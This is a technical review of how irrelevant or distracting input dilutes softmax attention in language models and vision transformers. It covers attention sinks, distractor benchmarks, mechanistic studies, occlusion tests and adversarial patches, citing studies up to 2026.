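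Park illustrated the difference with sentences from 77 categories of banking question. With one sentence per category, ordinary attention gave the relevant sentence an average weight of 0.379. Expanding 38 of the irrelevant categories to eight sentences each lowered this to 0.288 if the sentences were exact copies and, as the theory suggests, even further if they were different, to 0.234. Averaging raised the weight to 0.440 with the varied sentences, but reduced it to 0.005 when the relevant sentence shared a group with three irrelevant ones.

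### Where measured attention departs from the theory

Ghaffari and colleagues also tested their assumption that scores are independent and normally distributed. They placed a sentence containing a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 filler sentences and measured the logarithm of the attention weight on each filler sentence in two language models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B.

Extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution, and Gemma's values moved further from normal as the number of sentences grew. A sentence's position affected its weight regardless of content. With 100 sentences, the values were clearly not independent in either model. Dependence can make a very high distractor score either more or less likely, so these departures don't all make the theory's predictions too optimistic.

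After the researchers standardized the values, Llama's highest values averaged 93% to 97% of the predicted $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Gemma's were close to the prediction with 20 and 100 sentences but about 50% above it with 50. However, $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ overestimates the maximum for small $n$. For 100 independent standard normal values, the formula gives 3.0, but the expected maximum is about 2.5. Llama's average was 2.96. The most distracting sentences therefore stood out more than the assumptions imply, even where the formula seemed to fit.

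### Attention sinks when nothing is relevant

Softmax weights add up to one even when a head has nothing useful to retrieve. If 100 irrelevant tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.01 and the head outputs the average of their value vectors. Trained transformers often avoid this with an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that takes most of the weight regardless of the input's content. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, so attending to them adds very little to the output.

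*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for some tasks. In the task it analyses, each input begins with a special start token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero. Some attention heads in real models have a similar pattern, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

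The theorem says that a one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must, with high probability, give nearly all its weight to the start token at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the model gives ordinary tokens noticeable weight at a position where it should output zero.
2. To keep the output near zero, the matrix that produces the value vectors must shrink those tokens to almost nothing.
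3. At the trigger, the same matrix has to pass on the content of those tokens, which it can no longer do.

With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one position.

ReLU attention doesn't have this problem because its weights don't have to add up to one. It sets negative scores to zero and, in this version, divides the rest by the number of tokens so far, excluding the start token, so a head can give every token zero weight. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task exactly with no weight on the start token at non-trigger positions. In experiments, softmax models developed strong sinks during training, but ReLU models didn't.

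These theorems cover stacks of attention layers without the other parts of a transformer. A model with a gate after attention could shrink the output to zero instead, and such models don't develop sinks.

Dilution affects attention sinks too. If the sink scores 10 and each irrelevant token scores 0, the sink gets about 69% of the weight when there are 10,000 irrelevant tokens but only 18% when there are 100,000. A head that stays inactive on short inputs may therefore start adding irrelevant content on long ones.

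### When a small weight is enough

Whether a small weight causes a wrong answer depends partly on what the distractors contribute. Suppose the margin is 5, the relevant token has the value +1, and each distractor has the value +1 or −1 at random. With 1,000 distractors, the relevant token contributes 0.13 to the weighted sum and the distractors' total has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the sum almost always has the right sign. With 10,000 distractors, the sign is still right about 93% of the time, although the relevant token's weight is only 0.015. But if every distractor had the value −1, the sign would be wrong in both cases.

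A small weight on the evidence can also be harmless when most of the attention goes to a sink. If the evidence has a weight of 0.10, the sink 0.89 and the distractors 0.01 in total, the evidence still has ten times the weight of the distractors, and later layers can amplify the remaining signal.

A transformer with several layers and heads has more ways to compensate. One head may stay sharp while others disperse, and skip connections can preserve information that attention has diluted. Veličković and colleagues note that later layers can then enlarge the score differences again. They also argue that errors become unavoidable, even in a deep transformer, once the weights are too small for the computer's number format to represent their effect. That point could lie far beyond any input length people use.

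In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) measured how far the attention weight on the evidence can fall before a model's answers get worse. Five language models with up to 3 billion parameters had to recall a four-digit code from a text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the error stayed near zero until this weight fell to about 0.35, roughly half its level in a short text, and rose steeply below that. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in error, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the text's length explained only 2% to 8%.

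The relationship was much weaker when no other statement gave a different code for the same item. In those texts the weight explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, probably in part because there were few errors to explain. Liu didn't change the weights directly, so the experiment doesn't show that lost attention caused the errors. A contradictory statement could lower the weight on the evidence and also mislead the model in some other way.

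## How well do language models ignore irrelevant text?

Irrelevant text still lowers the accuracy of many language models. The drop is usually largest when the text resembles the evidence the model needs. Models often attend more to distractors when they answer incorrectly. But they can get the answer wrong even when they attend to the right part of the input, so misplaced attention doesn't fully explain the errors.

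### From arithmetic problems to current models

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an influential early test, showed that adding irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems sharply reduced models' accuracy. For example, a problem about the price of apples might also mention the shopkeeper's age, and a model may use that number in its calculation. The best models are now far better than those of 2023, but researchers still use the same method.

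Newer tests use longer inputs and stronger models, but they lag behind the newest models. *Lost in the Noise*, one of the broadest comparisons, covers only models from 2025, so it doesn't measure how well the strongest models of late 2026 ignore distractors.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) suggests that irrelevant text still makes language models less accurate. It describes a test in which a model answers factual questions with or without documents that don't contain the answer. The documents lowered the model's scores by 30% to 40%. The test was a little unfair, because the prompt began with four worked examples whose documents did contain the answers, which made it reasonable to look for the answer in the documents again. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%.

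A model may not be robust even if its accuracy doesn't fall. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that average accuracy hides individual predictions that flip when a model receives irrelevant text. If 10 answers out of 100 change from right to wrong and 10 others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, although the added text changed a fifth of the answers. Retention would show the 10 lost answers, because it counts only the questions that the model got right without the distractor.

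### Eleven tasks with three kinds of distractor

*Lost in the Noise* combines 11 existing datasets that cover answering questions from documents, difficult reasoning, alignment (including social bias) and tool use. Seven models answered 2,766 questions without distractors and again with each kind of distractor. Some distractors were random documents from an unrelated question-answering dataset, and others were random chat histories from real conversations between users and a chatbot. A language model wrote a third kind, called hard negatives, to resemble each question.

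The table gives scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six of the datasets:

| Task | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopRAG (questions across documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| MuSiQue (questions across documents) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
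| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench retail (customer service with tools) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Hard negatives more than halved scores on the two tasks that require finding evidence in documents, while random text barely changed them. On the maths problems, which contain everything needed to solve them, hard negatives lowered scores no more than random text did. Even unrelated chat lowered scores on the customer service task, perhaps because an old conversation looks like part of the current one.

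The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, depends heavily on its use of the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero can pull down a long way. The 80% drop belongs to a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8 with hard negatives. The losses are still large with an ordinary average. The small model's average across its 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls by 29% instead of 38%.

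The stronger models weren't always more robust. On either kind of average, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than gpt-oss-120b without distractors but slightly lower with hard negatives.

The study also concludes that random text is enough to undermine alignment, and cites Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the bias test. However, its results table lists the 60.5 under hard negatives, and Gemini scored 90.0 with random documents. Results from smaller models support the conclusion better. For example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 82.0 to 54.0 on the same test with random documents.

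Giving the models tools, such as a document search and a calculator, improved their results on clean inputs but worsened them when distractors were present. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool outputs and that an early error carries over into later steps. When a distractor was more similar to the question, models wrote longer reasoning but were less accurate. Longer distractors didn't lengthen the reasoning, which suggests that the extra text dealt with material that only looked relevant.

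### Hard distractors in long inputs

*The First Drop of Ink* varies the share of hard distractors in an input while keeping its length the same. Each input contains one passage with the answer, and the rest is a mixture of hard and weaker distractors. The hard distractors are Wikipedia passages on a similar topic that don't contain the answer. The weaker ones are either random Wikipedia passages or repetitions of a filler text that begins "The grass is green".

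The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, in inputs of about 128,000 tokens with filler as the weaker distractor:

| Share of hard distractors | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 87.0 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 |

Accuracy fell by 25 points, and the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of that loss. If every hard distractor had lowered accuracy equally, the first 10% would have caused only 10% of the loss.

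The researchers explain this by the weight that hard distractors take in softmax, where one of their tokens counts about as much as 340 filler tokens. If $p$ is the share of hard distractors and the relevant passage has only a small part of the total weight, that weight is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 339p}$$

At $p = 1\%$, the relevant passage keeps about 23% of its original weight. At $p = 10\%$ it keeps only about 3%, so adding more hard distractors can reduce it only slightly more.

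This explains the general shape of the curve, but accuracy falls later than the formula suggests. At 1%, the relevant passage should already have lost about three quarters of its attention weight, yet accuracy had fallen by only 1.5 points. The model could evidently answer most questions with much less attention on the evidence.

The "first drop" is also a lot of text in a long input. Each passage has roughly 100 to 150 tokens, so an input of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,000 passages, and 10% of them is about 100 hard distractors. In inputs of 4,000 tokens, 10% is only about three passages, and accuracy was 89.0% without hard distractors and 89.5% with them.

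Random passages can do considerable damage too. The next table compares inputs of about 128,000 tokens in which all the distractors are of one kind:

| Model and questions | Filler | Random passages | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 87.0% | 82.5% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 70.0% | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 68.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
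| Llama-3.2-1B, Natural Questions | 55.5% | 30.5% | 23.0% |

Random passages had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, they lowered its accuracy almost as much as hard distractors did. Each figure comes from 200 questions, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. The accuracy gap between filler and random passages, however, is over 20 points in the last three rows.

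In a further experiment, researchers shortened inputs of 131,000 tokens step by step, removing hard distractors in one version and random passages in the other. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both versions until 47,000 tokens remained. Removing hard distractors worked clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when hard distractors made up 3% of all distractors.

In the version that removed random passages, accuracy improved even though the number of hard distractors stayed constant. The formula would predict almost no gain if random passages drew as little attention as filler. So either they draw much more attention than filler does, or long inputs cause problems that the formula leaves out.

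### Irrelevant, related and contradictory text

Distractor tests often mix three kinds of text that place different demands on a model. Irrelevant text has nothing to do with the question. Related but wrong text shares the question's topic or format but answers another question. Contradictory text gives a different answer to the same question, so the model has to choose between conflicting answers.

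Ghaffari and colleagues compared the first two in a test with 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in total. One record answered a question such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" The other 299 were of one of these kinds:

- notes about unrelated objects
- other facts from the same fictional world
- records with the same wording about other characters, giving their castles
- records with the same wording about characters who share the surname.

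Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B answered every question correctly with the first two kinds of distractor. When the distractors were identically worded records about other characters, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude, 96.7% for GPT-4.1 and about 85% for Gemma. Surprisingly, accuracy rose when the characters shared a surname, to 100% for Claude, 98.3% for GPT-4.1 and about 89% for Gemma.

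The samples were small. Claude's drop, the only statistically significant one, consisted of 4 errors in 36 answers. Many calls to the models also failed, including 35% of those to Claude and 96% of those to Gemma. GPT-4.1 made three errors in total and cited the correct record each time, so its errors seem to have arisen after it found the evidence.

Ghaffari and colleagues also made their secret-code test harder for Gemma-3-4B. They replaced some of 50 filler sentences with decoys that had the same wording as the true sentence but a different number. Each accuracy figure comes from 15 trials:

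| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 67 | 33 | 40 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random choice among the codes (%) | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The decoys contradicted the true statement, and nothing in the text showed which code was the true one, so better attention could not have told them apart. The results are close to what a random choice would give, though the researchers interpret the steep fall in accuracy as interference from a few confusable distractors. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the decoys had a different label, such as "backup code", and also with up to 400 sentences of generic filler.

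A test of GPT-4o was fairer because the surrounding story indicated which value the question was about. The model answered correctly in all 10 trials with 100 sentences, and in 8 of 10 trials at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. Every error was a decoy value from the text. This suggests that the model confused related statements, though ten trials per length are too few to estimate how often this happens.

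### Does attention to distractors cause the errors?

*Lost in the Noise* examines Qwen3-4B-Thinking on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant text added. One problem mentions a cat and a dog, and the added text gives probabilities about the animals' weights. The model gave the added text much more attention when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

The link between extra attention to distractors and wrong answers is only a correlation in one small model. A confusing problem could cause both, and a model may need to attend to a distractor before rejecting it.

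*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) identifies "intrusion heads" in language models, which are attention heads that attend to an irrelevant sentence placed before a factual question. The irrelevant sentence also lowers the model's score for the correct answer. Both effects appeared whether the sentence concerned physics, another country or the same country as the question. The main tests used the most damaging sentence for each question. Randomly chosen sentences gave the same pattern but did less damage.

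Changing the input or the network directly gives stronger evidence about causes. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied features in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each feature is a direction in the output of an attention head, and many respond to simple word patterns. One responds near the end of a web address, when "://" appears before "com". It responds less if "twitter" also appears, because "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and itself lowers the feature's activation.

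Suppose that "://" contributes +1 to the feature and "twitter" contributes −0.5, but "twitter" has an attention score 1 higher. Softmax then gives "twitter" 73% of the weight, and the feature's value falls from 1 to 0.27 − 0.37 = −0.10, so the feature switches off.

To test this mechanism, Friedman and colleagues put such distracting words at the start of real texts, repeating them up to four times. The more copies they added, the weaker the features became on average. This effect came through attention, because they ran the test in the model's first layer, where the added words can otherwise affect a head's output at a later position only by shifting the positions of the other words.

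However, the researchers measured the features, not whether the model's predictions got worse. Losing a feature can even be useful. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" predicts "English", but "Montreal" suppresses that prediction because it is relevant and draws attention away from the general pattern.

### Finding the right item but using it badly

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested whether errors come from attending to the wrong item or from misusing the right one. The models performed the N-back task, in which they read a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter $N$ positions earlier. In the series r, t, k, r with $N = 2$, the correct answer for the last letter is "no match", because the letter two positions earlier is t. The first r is a lure because it matches the last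 letter but is three positions back.

Gong tested 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. At $N = 2$, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures one position away from the target, but for only 4% of other non-matches.

When models missed a true match, the attention heads most important to the task had usually attended to the right letter, so sharper attention couldn't have corrected most of these errors. The median share of misses in which these heads attended elsewhere was 16% at $N = 2$, 7% at $N = 3$ and 8% at $N = 4$.

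The pattern reversed when models fell for lures. In 91% to 96% of these errors, a neighbouring line, usually the one with the lure, received more attention than the target. Gong argues that this extra attention, though it resembles distraction, isn't itself the mistake, because these heads search for the same letter and the model can check its position later. At $N = 2$, the model hardly used the information in its internal activations. A simple classifier that read them could distinguish matches from lures almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, while the model's own answers reached only 0.63.

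Gong then changed the models in two ways and measured sensitivity ($d'$), the gap between a model's average responses to matches and non-matches, divided by their spread. Zero means chance performance. Sharpening the three most important heads with a temperature of 0.67 raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about each distractor's letter raised it by 0.60. Removing equally large random parts of the internal state had almost no effect.

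A simple formula shows why removing distractor content can help more. If $\alpha$ is the fraction removed, then

$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

Here $S$ is the signal from the target, $\beta$ is the distractors' bias (negative when lures push the model towards "match"), $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance they add, and $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance from all other noise. With $S = 2$, $\beta = -0.5$ and both variances equal to 1, removing half of the distractor content raises $d'$ from 1.06 to 1.57. Sharpening a head that already gives 90% of its weight to the target can remove only the distractor content in the other 10%, and it leaves other heads unchanged.

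The comparison doesn't completely separate attention from content. Gong removed the distractors' letter information in every layer, and later layers compute their attention scores from the altered vectors. A lure that has lost half of its letter identity should match the current letter less well and receive less attention, so some of the improvement could come from better attention. The method also requires knowing in advance which item is the target, which makes it useful as an experiment but not as a practical remedy.

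The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, was also an exception. Its important heads attended elsewhere in 68% of misses at $N = 2$ and 51% at $N = 3$. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so these few heads may reveal less about them. Removing distractor content still more than doubled $d'$ at $N = 3$, from 1.60 to 3.38.

Sharpening attention didn't help in long documents either. *The First Drop of Ink* reports that lowering the temperature of Llama-3.1-8B's attention to 0.9 reduced accuracy at every proportion of hard distractors tested. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned to work with a temperature of 1.

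### Unusual capitalisation

More attention on the correct answer doesn't always help. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case of texts. In their main tests, they put the answer in capitals ("PARIS") or alternating case ("pArIs") and either left the surrounding text unchanged or made it lowercase.

In Qwen2.5-7B, alternating case raised the answer's share of attention the most, by up to 2.8 percentage points, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points. Capitals on a lowercase background raised the answer's share of attention by 2.1 points and accuracy by 1.9. Alternating case was much more harmful in Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered accuracy by as much as 14 points.

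Alternating case probably makes words harder for the model to read, because it may split them into unfamiliar tokens. The gain from capitals isn't clear evidence that attention helps either, because two of the three main text benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, where capitalizing only the correct answer would hint at which one it is.

The researchers mostly changed the case of the answer, so these results provide little direct evidence about distractors. A more relevant test put the surrounding text in capitals and the answer in lowercase. Accuracy fell, but attention on the answer barely changed, so a loss of attention doesn't obviously explain the drop.

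In two text models that reason before answering, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20b, these changes typically moved accuracy by less than 0.5 points. In models that also process images, however, unusual letter case in the text prompt reduced attention to the image by 12% on average, and the models that reason shifted most. In Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, capitals surrounded by alternating case reduced attention to the image by 44%.

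### Comparisons with models that lack attention

Almost none of these experiments include a matched model without attention, so they show limits of attention but not whether it makes language models more or less robust overall. A model without attention might do much worse at finding one passage among a thousand.

In a small comparison, Gong trained several kinds of network from scratch on the N-back task. A minimal transformer with one attention layer did poorly, with $d'$ falling from 2.67 at $N = 1$ to 2.15 at $N = 6$. Adding a second layer and skip connections raised $d'$ to between 6.4 and 7.2 at every $N$. Two recurrent networks without attention, an LSTM and an LRU, did slightly better, with $d'$ of at least 7.9. Recurrent networks read the input in order and carry information forward in a state of fixed size, here 512 numbers.

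Some recurrent networks did worse with a smaller state. With a state of 32 numbers, the LSTM's $d'$ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as $N$ increased, while the LRU's hardly changed. A selective state-space model also has a fixed-size state, but the input determines what it keeps. Its $d'$ fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with a state of 512 numbers. Distractors can therefore also interfere with models that don't use softmax attention.

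The networks differ in more than their use of attention, so this isn't a matched comparison. The task also suits recurrent networks, which need to retain only the last few letters. But if a long document comes before the question, a recurrent network has to select what to keep before the question is available to indicate which passage matters, whereas a transformer can still attend to every passage after processing the question.

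## Does attention make image models more robust to irrelevant or corrupted regions?

Vision transformers, which process images with attention, usually cope better with missing or corrupted regions than older convolutional networks do. Much of this advantage comes from training methods and other parts of the architecture, and convolutional networks that adopt similar methods and designs can match vision transformers on several tests. Attention also adds a weakness, because an attacker can design a tiny region that attracts attention from the whole image.

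### How the two kinds of network combine image regions

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In every layer, each patch can attend to all the others. Many models add a class token, which collects information from the patches for the final prediction.

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, often only 3 pixels wide. A filter's weights are the same at every position and for every image, so the network can't give less weight to regions that look irrelevant. Distant regions can influence each other only after several layers. Ten successive filters of width 3 cover 21 pixels, although most networks also shrink the image between layers, which lets later filters cover more of it.

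Vision transformers differ from convolutional networks much as graph attention differs from graph convolution. A vision transformer can in principle give a blank patch almost no weight, while a convolution combines the patch with its neighbours in fixed proportions.

### Removing patches from an image

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) by blacking out random patches of ImageNet photographs. With half of the patches blacked out, a vision transformer called DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network of about the same size, scored 0.1%, no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, scored 37% even with 90% of the image blacked out.

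Attention seemed to shift away from the blank patches. DeiT-B's early layers attended to all areas of the image, while its later layers attended mostly to the areas that remained. Its final features also changed less than ResNet-50's when half of the patches were missing. The correlation with the features of the intact image was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

However, the models also differed in training. DeiT models are trained on heavily altered images, including ones in which a rectangle from another photograph covers part of the scene (CutMix), so they have already been trained on partly hidden objects. When Naseer and colleagues tested noise, blur and similar corruption, DeiT-S had a mean corruption error of 54.6, where lower is better. ResNet-50 had 76.7 when trained without altered images and 65.3 when trained with them, so the change in training removed about half of the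 gap.

*Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) repeated the patch-removal test and again found vision transformers more robust than ResNet-50. Models that combine a vision transformer with a language model also stayed fairly accurate.

### Comparisons with matched training

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) more fairly compares DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, with ResNet-50, which has 25 million. After 100 passes through ImageNet, they scored 76.8% and 76.9% on ordinary images. The researchers then gave ResNet-50 parts of the transformer's training recipe and design to see which differences in robustness would disappear.

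| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, best version | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pixel attacks, after training on such attacks | 32.3% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Accuracy with adversarial texture patches | 19.7% | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Accuracy on unusually difficult photographs | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| Accuracy on images with altered textures | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

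Giving ResNet-50 the smoother activation function that transformers use was enough to remove their advantage against pixel attacks. Against texture patches, CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1%, slightly above DeiT-S, and adding other random distortions raised it to 52.4%.

DeiT-S's advantage over ResNet-50 on corrupted and unusual images shrank but did not disappear. Bai and colleagues still found an advantage when they trained ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's predictions, and when they compared DeiT-S with a convolutional network twice its size. They concluded that the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture was responsible.

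That conclusion went further than the evidence, because the two architectures differ in more than attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), some of the same researchers gave convolutional networks three other features of transformers: an initial step that cuts the image into patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. All the networks used the same training recipe and about as much computation as DeiT-S.

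Cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels lowered one network's mean corruption error from 47.7 to 42.5, just below DeiT-S's 42.8, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 80.0% to 77.9%. With all three changes, the best convolutional network had a corruption error of 42.3. It also beat DeiT-S by 2.4 to 4.0 points on altered textures, artistic renditions and sketches.

So attention isn't necessary for this level of robustness. Like attention, the larger filters combine information from a wide area, but their weights don't depend on the image. The network therefore matched DeiT-S without being able to select which regions to discount. That ability ought to matter more when patches are missing, which these benchmarks didn't test.

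Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, reached a similar conclusion with more modern convolutional networks. They found that neither kind of network was clearly more robust and that both relied too much on textures and backgrounds. A more recent review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), still reports that vision transformers often handle natural corruption better than convolutional networks but are just as vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

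### Occlusion in a newer test

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts et al., 2025) compared versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. One used a vision transformer with 150 million parameters, and the other used a convolutional network with 178 million. Choosing among 18 vehicle types, both correctly identified 34.8% of unobstructed vehicles.

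The researchers covered from 0% to 100% of each image with grey shapes. They averaged accuracy over these levels and divided the average by accuracy on the clean images, so a score of 100% would mean no loss of accuracy.

| Type of occlusion | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Snow (dots of 1–3 pixels) | 38.2% | 60.0% |
| Rain (thin streaks) | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Random grid cells | 48.9% | 64.5% |
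| Vertical bars | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| One block sliding across the image | 72.2% | 74.8% |

The transformer's advantage was large for scattered occlusion and small for a single block. Van Woerden and colleagues attribute this difference to attention, which lets the model relate distant regions from the first layer onward and so identify which features are reliable.

That may be part of the reason, but attention can't have helped just by selecting clean patches. When snow covers 20% of an image, a patch of 256 pixels has about 51 covered pixels on average, so hardly any patch is clean. The sliding block leaves whole patches clean, but most convolutional filters then cover either only clean pixels or only blank ones, so attention has less damage to prevent.

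Heatmaps of the regions that influenced the transformer's predictions also suggest that its focus was easily disrupted. When a sliding block hid part of the vehicle, the highlighted regions stayed on the visible part, but they began to drift into the background when rain covered 20% of the image. At 70% coverage, they were mostly off the vehicle. These heatmaps don't show attention weights, and they cover only a few examples.

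Training also affected robustness within the same architecture. Fitting a new classifier to a larger CLIP transformer raised its clean accuracy from 55.6% to 84.0% but lowered its snow score, which measures accuracy in snow relative to clean accuracy, from 54.0% to 36.0%. With 30% snow, the model with the new classifier was less accurate than the original (43.1% against 49.1%). Retraining the whole network gave 93.3% clean accuracy and a snow score of 44.5%. This score was lower than the original's because the retrained network's clean accuracy was much higher. Averaged over all levels of snow, the retrained network was right about 42% of the time and the original about 30%.

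The test is limited because the dataset had only about 50 images per vehicle type, the researchers ran each evaluation once, and the two CLIP models date from 2021.

### Misleading backgrounds

Even an uncorrupted background can mislead a model. If most training photographs of cows show grass, grass helps predict "cow", so training does not push attention to ignore it. The same problem arose with the graphs whose irrelevant base predicted the class during training. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) connects this problem to neural networks' general tendency to rely on simple features, even irrelevant ones.

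In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps, and pasted the objects onto other backgrounds. Transformers and convolutional networks both lost accuracy when the background didn't fit the object. Training on the recombined images reduced this loss, mainly by raising accuracy on unusual backgrounds. It also made one vision transformer, ViT-B, 11.2 points more accurate on corrupted images.

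The same method can test whether a model depends on where the object is. When the object was away from the centre, accuracy was on average 23.2% lower for ViT-B, which uses attention, and 24.0% lower for ResNet-50, which does not. Training on recombined images reduced these drops to 16.9% and 16.4%. Both models had evidently learned where objects usually appear, even though attention can in principle find an object anywhere in the image.

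Models trained on far more data still have this problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 associate objects with their usual backgrounds. Their final features for an image are roughly the sum of one part for the object and another for the background. The proposed remedy uses this structure to train the model to ignore backgrounds, and needs as few as 50 objects cut out of their images.

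### Attention that changes under noise

Noise across the whole image disrupts attention more than a blank region does, because it can change every attention score. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) found in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* that, in several vision transformers, nearly all patches concentrate their attention on the same very few patches. Adding random noise to an image could completely change which patches were favoured.

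Two changes that spread attention more widely together lowered the mean corruption error of FAN, then one of the most robust vision transformers, from 46.1 to 43.7. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 83.9% to 84.3%. The first change averages each patch's features with its neighbours' before the network computes attention, over an area that the network selects. The second adds a training penalty when different patches have similar attention weights.

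The first change works much like averaging over neighbours before attention in a noisy graph, probably because averaged features give less noisy scores in both cases. On its own, the penalty lowered the error slightly more, to 44.4 compared with 44.9 for the averaging. These gains support the idea that unstable attention does some harm, but they are modest. Some of the favoured patches may also be attention sinks, which can have high weights without adding much to the output.

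### Small patches that attract attention

An attacker can exploit the same tendency to concentrate on a few patches. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, designed adversarial patches that raise their own attention scores. Each patch measured 16 by 16 pixels, exactly one token, and sat in the top left corner of the image. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images under the strongest attack tested on each model:

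| Model | Share of image covered | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 86.4% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 82.0% | 39.8% |

The attack works because the queries of different patches are often similar, so a single key that matches their common pattern can score highly for nearly all of them. Training also tends to produce large query and key weights, which means a small change in one patch can greatly change its scores.

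Earlier tests probably underestimated this weakness. Standard attacks follow the gradient of the model's error, and softmax usually makes the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights very small. As a result, those attacks mainly changed a patch's content rather than how much attention it received. This may be one reason Naseer and colleagues found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial patches.

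A test on DETR, which uses a transformer to locate objects, gives more direct evidence that attention is responsible. A patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered one version's detection score from 54.4 to 2.1. The score fell just as far when the researchers designed the patch only to attract attention in the first transformer layer. They excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the loss came from objects elsewhere in the image.

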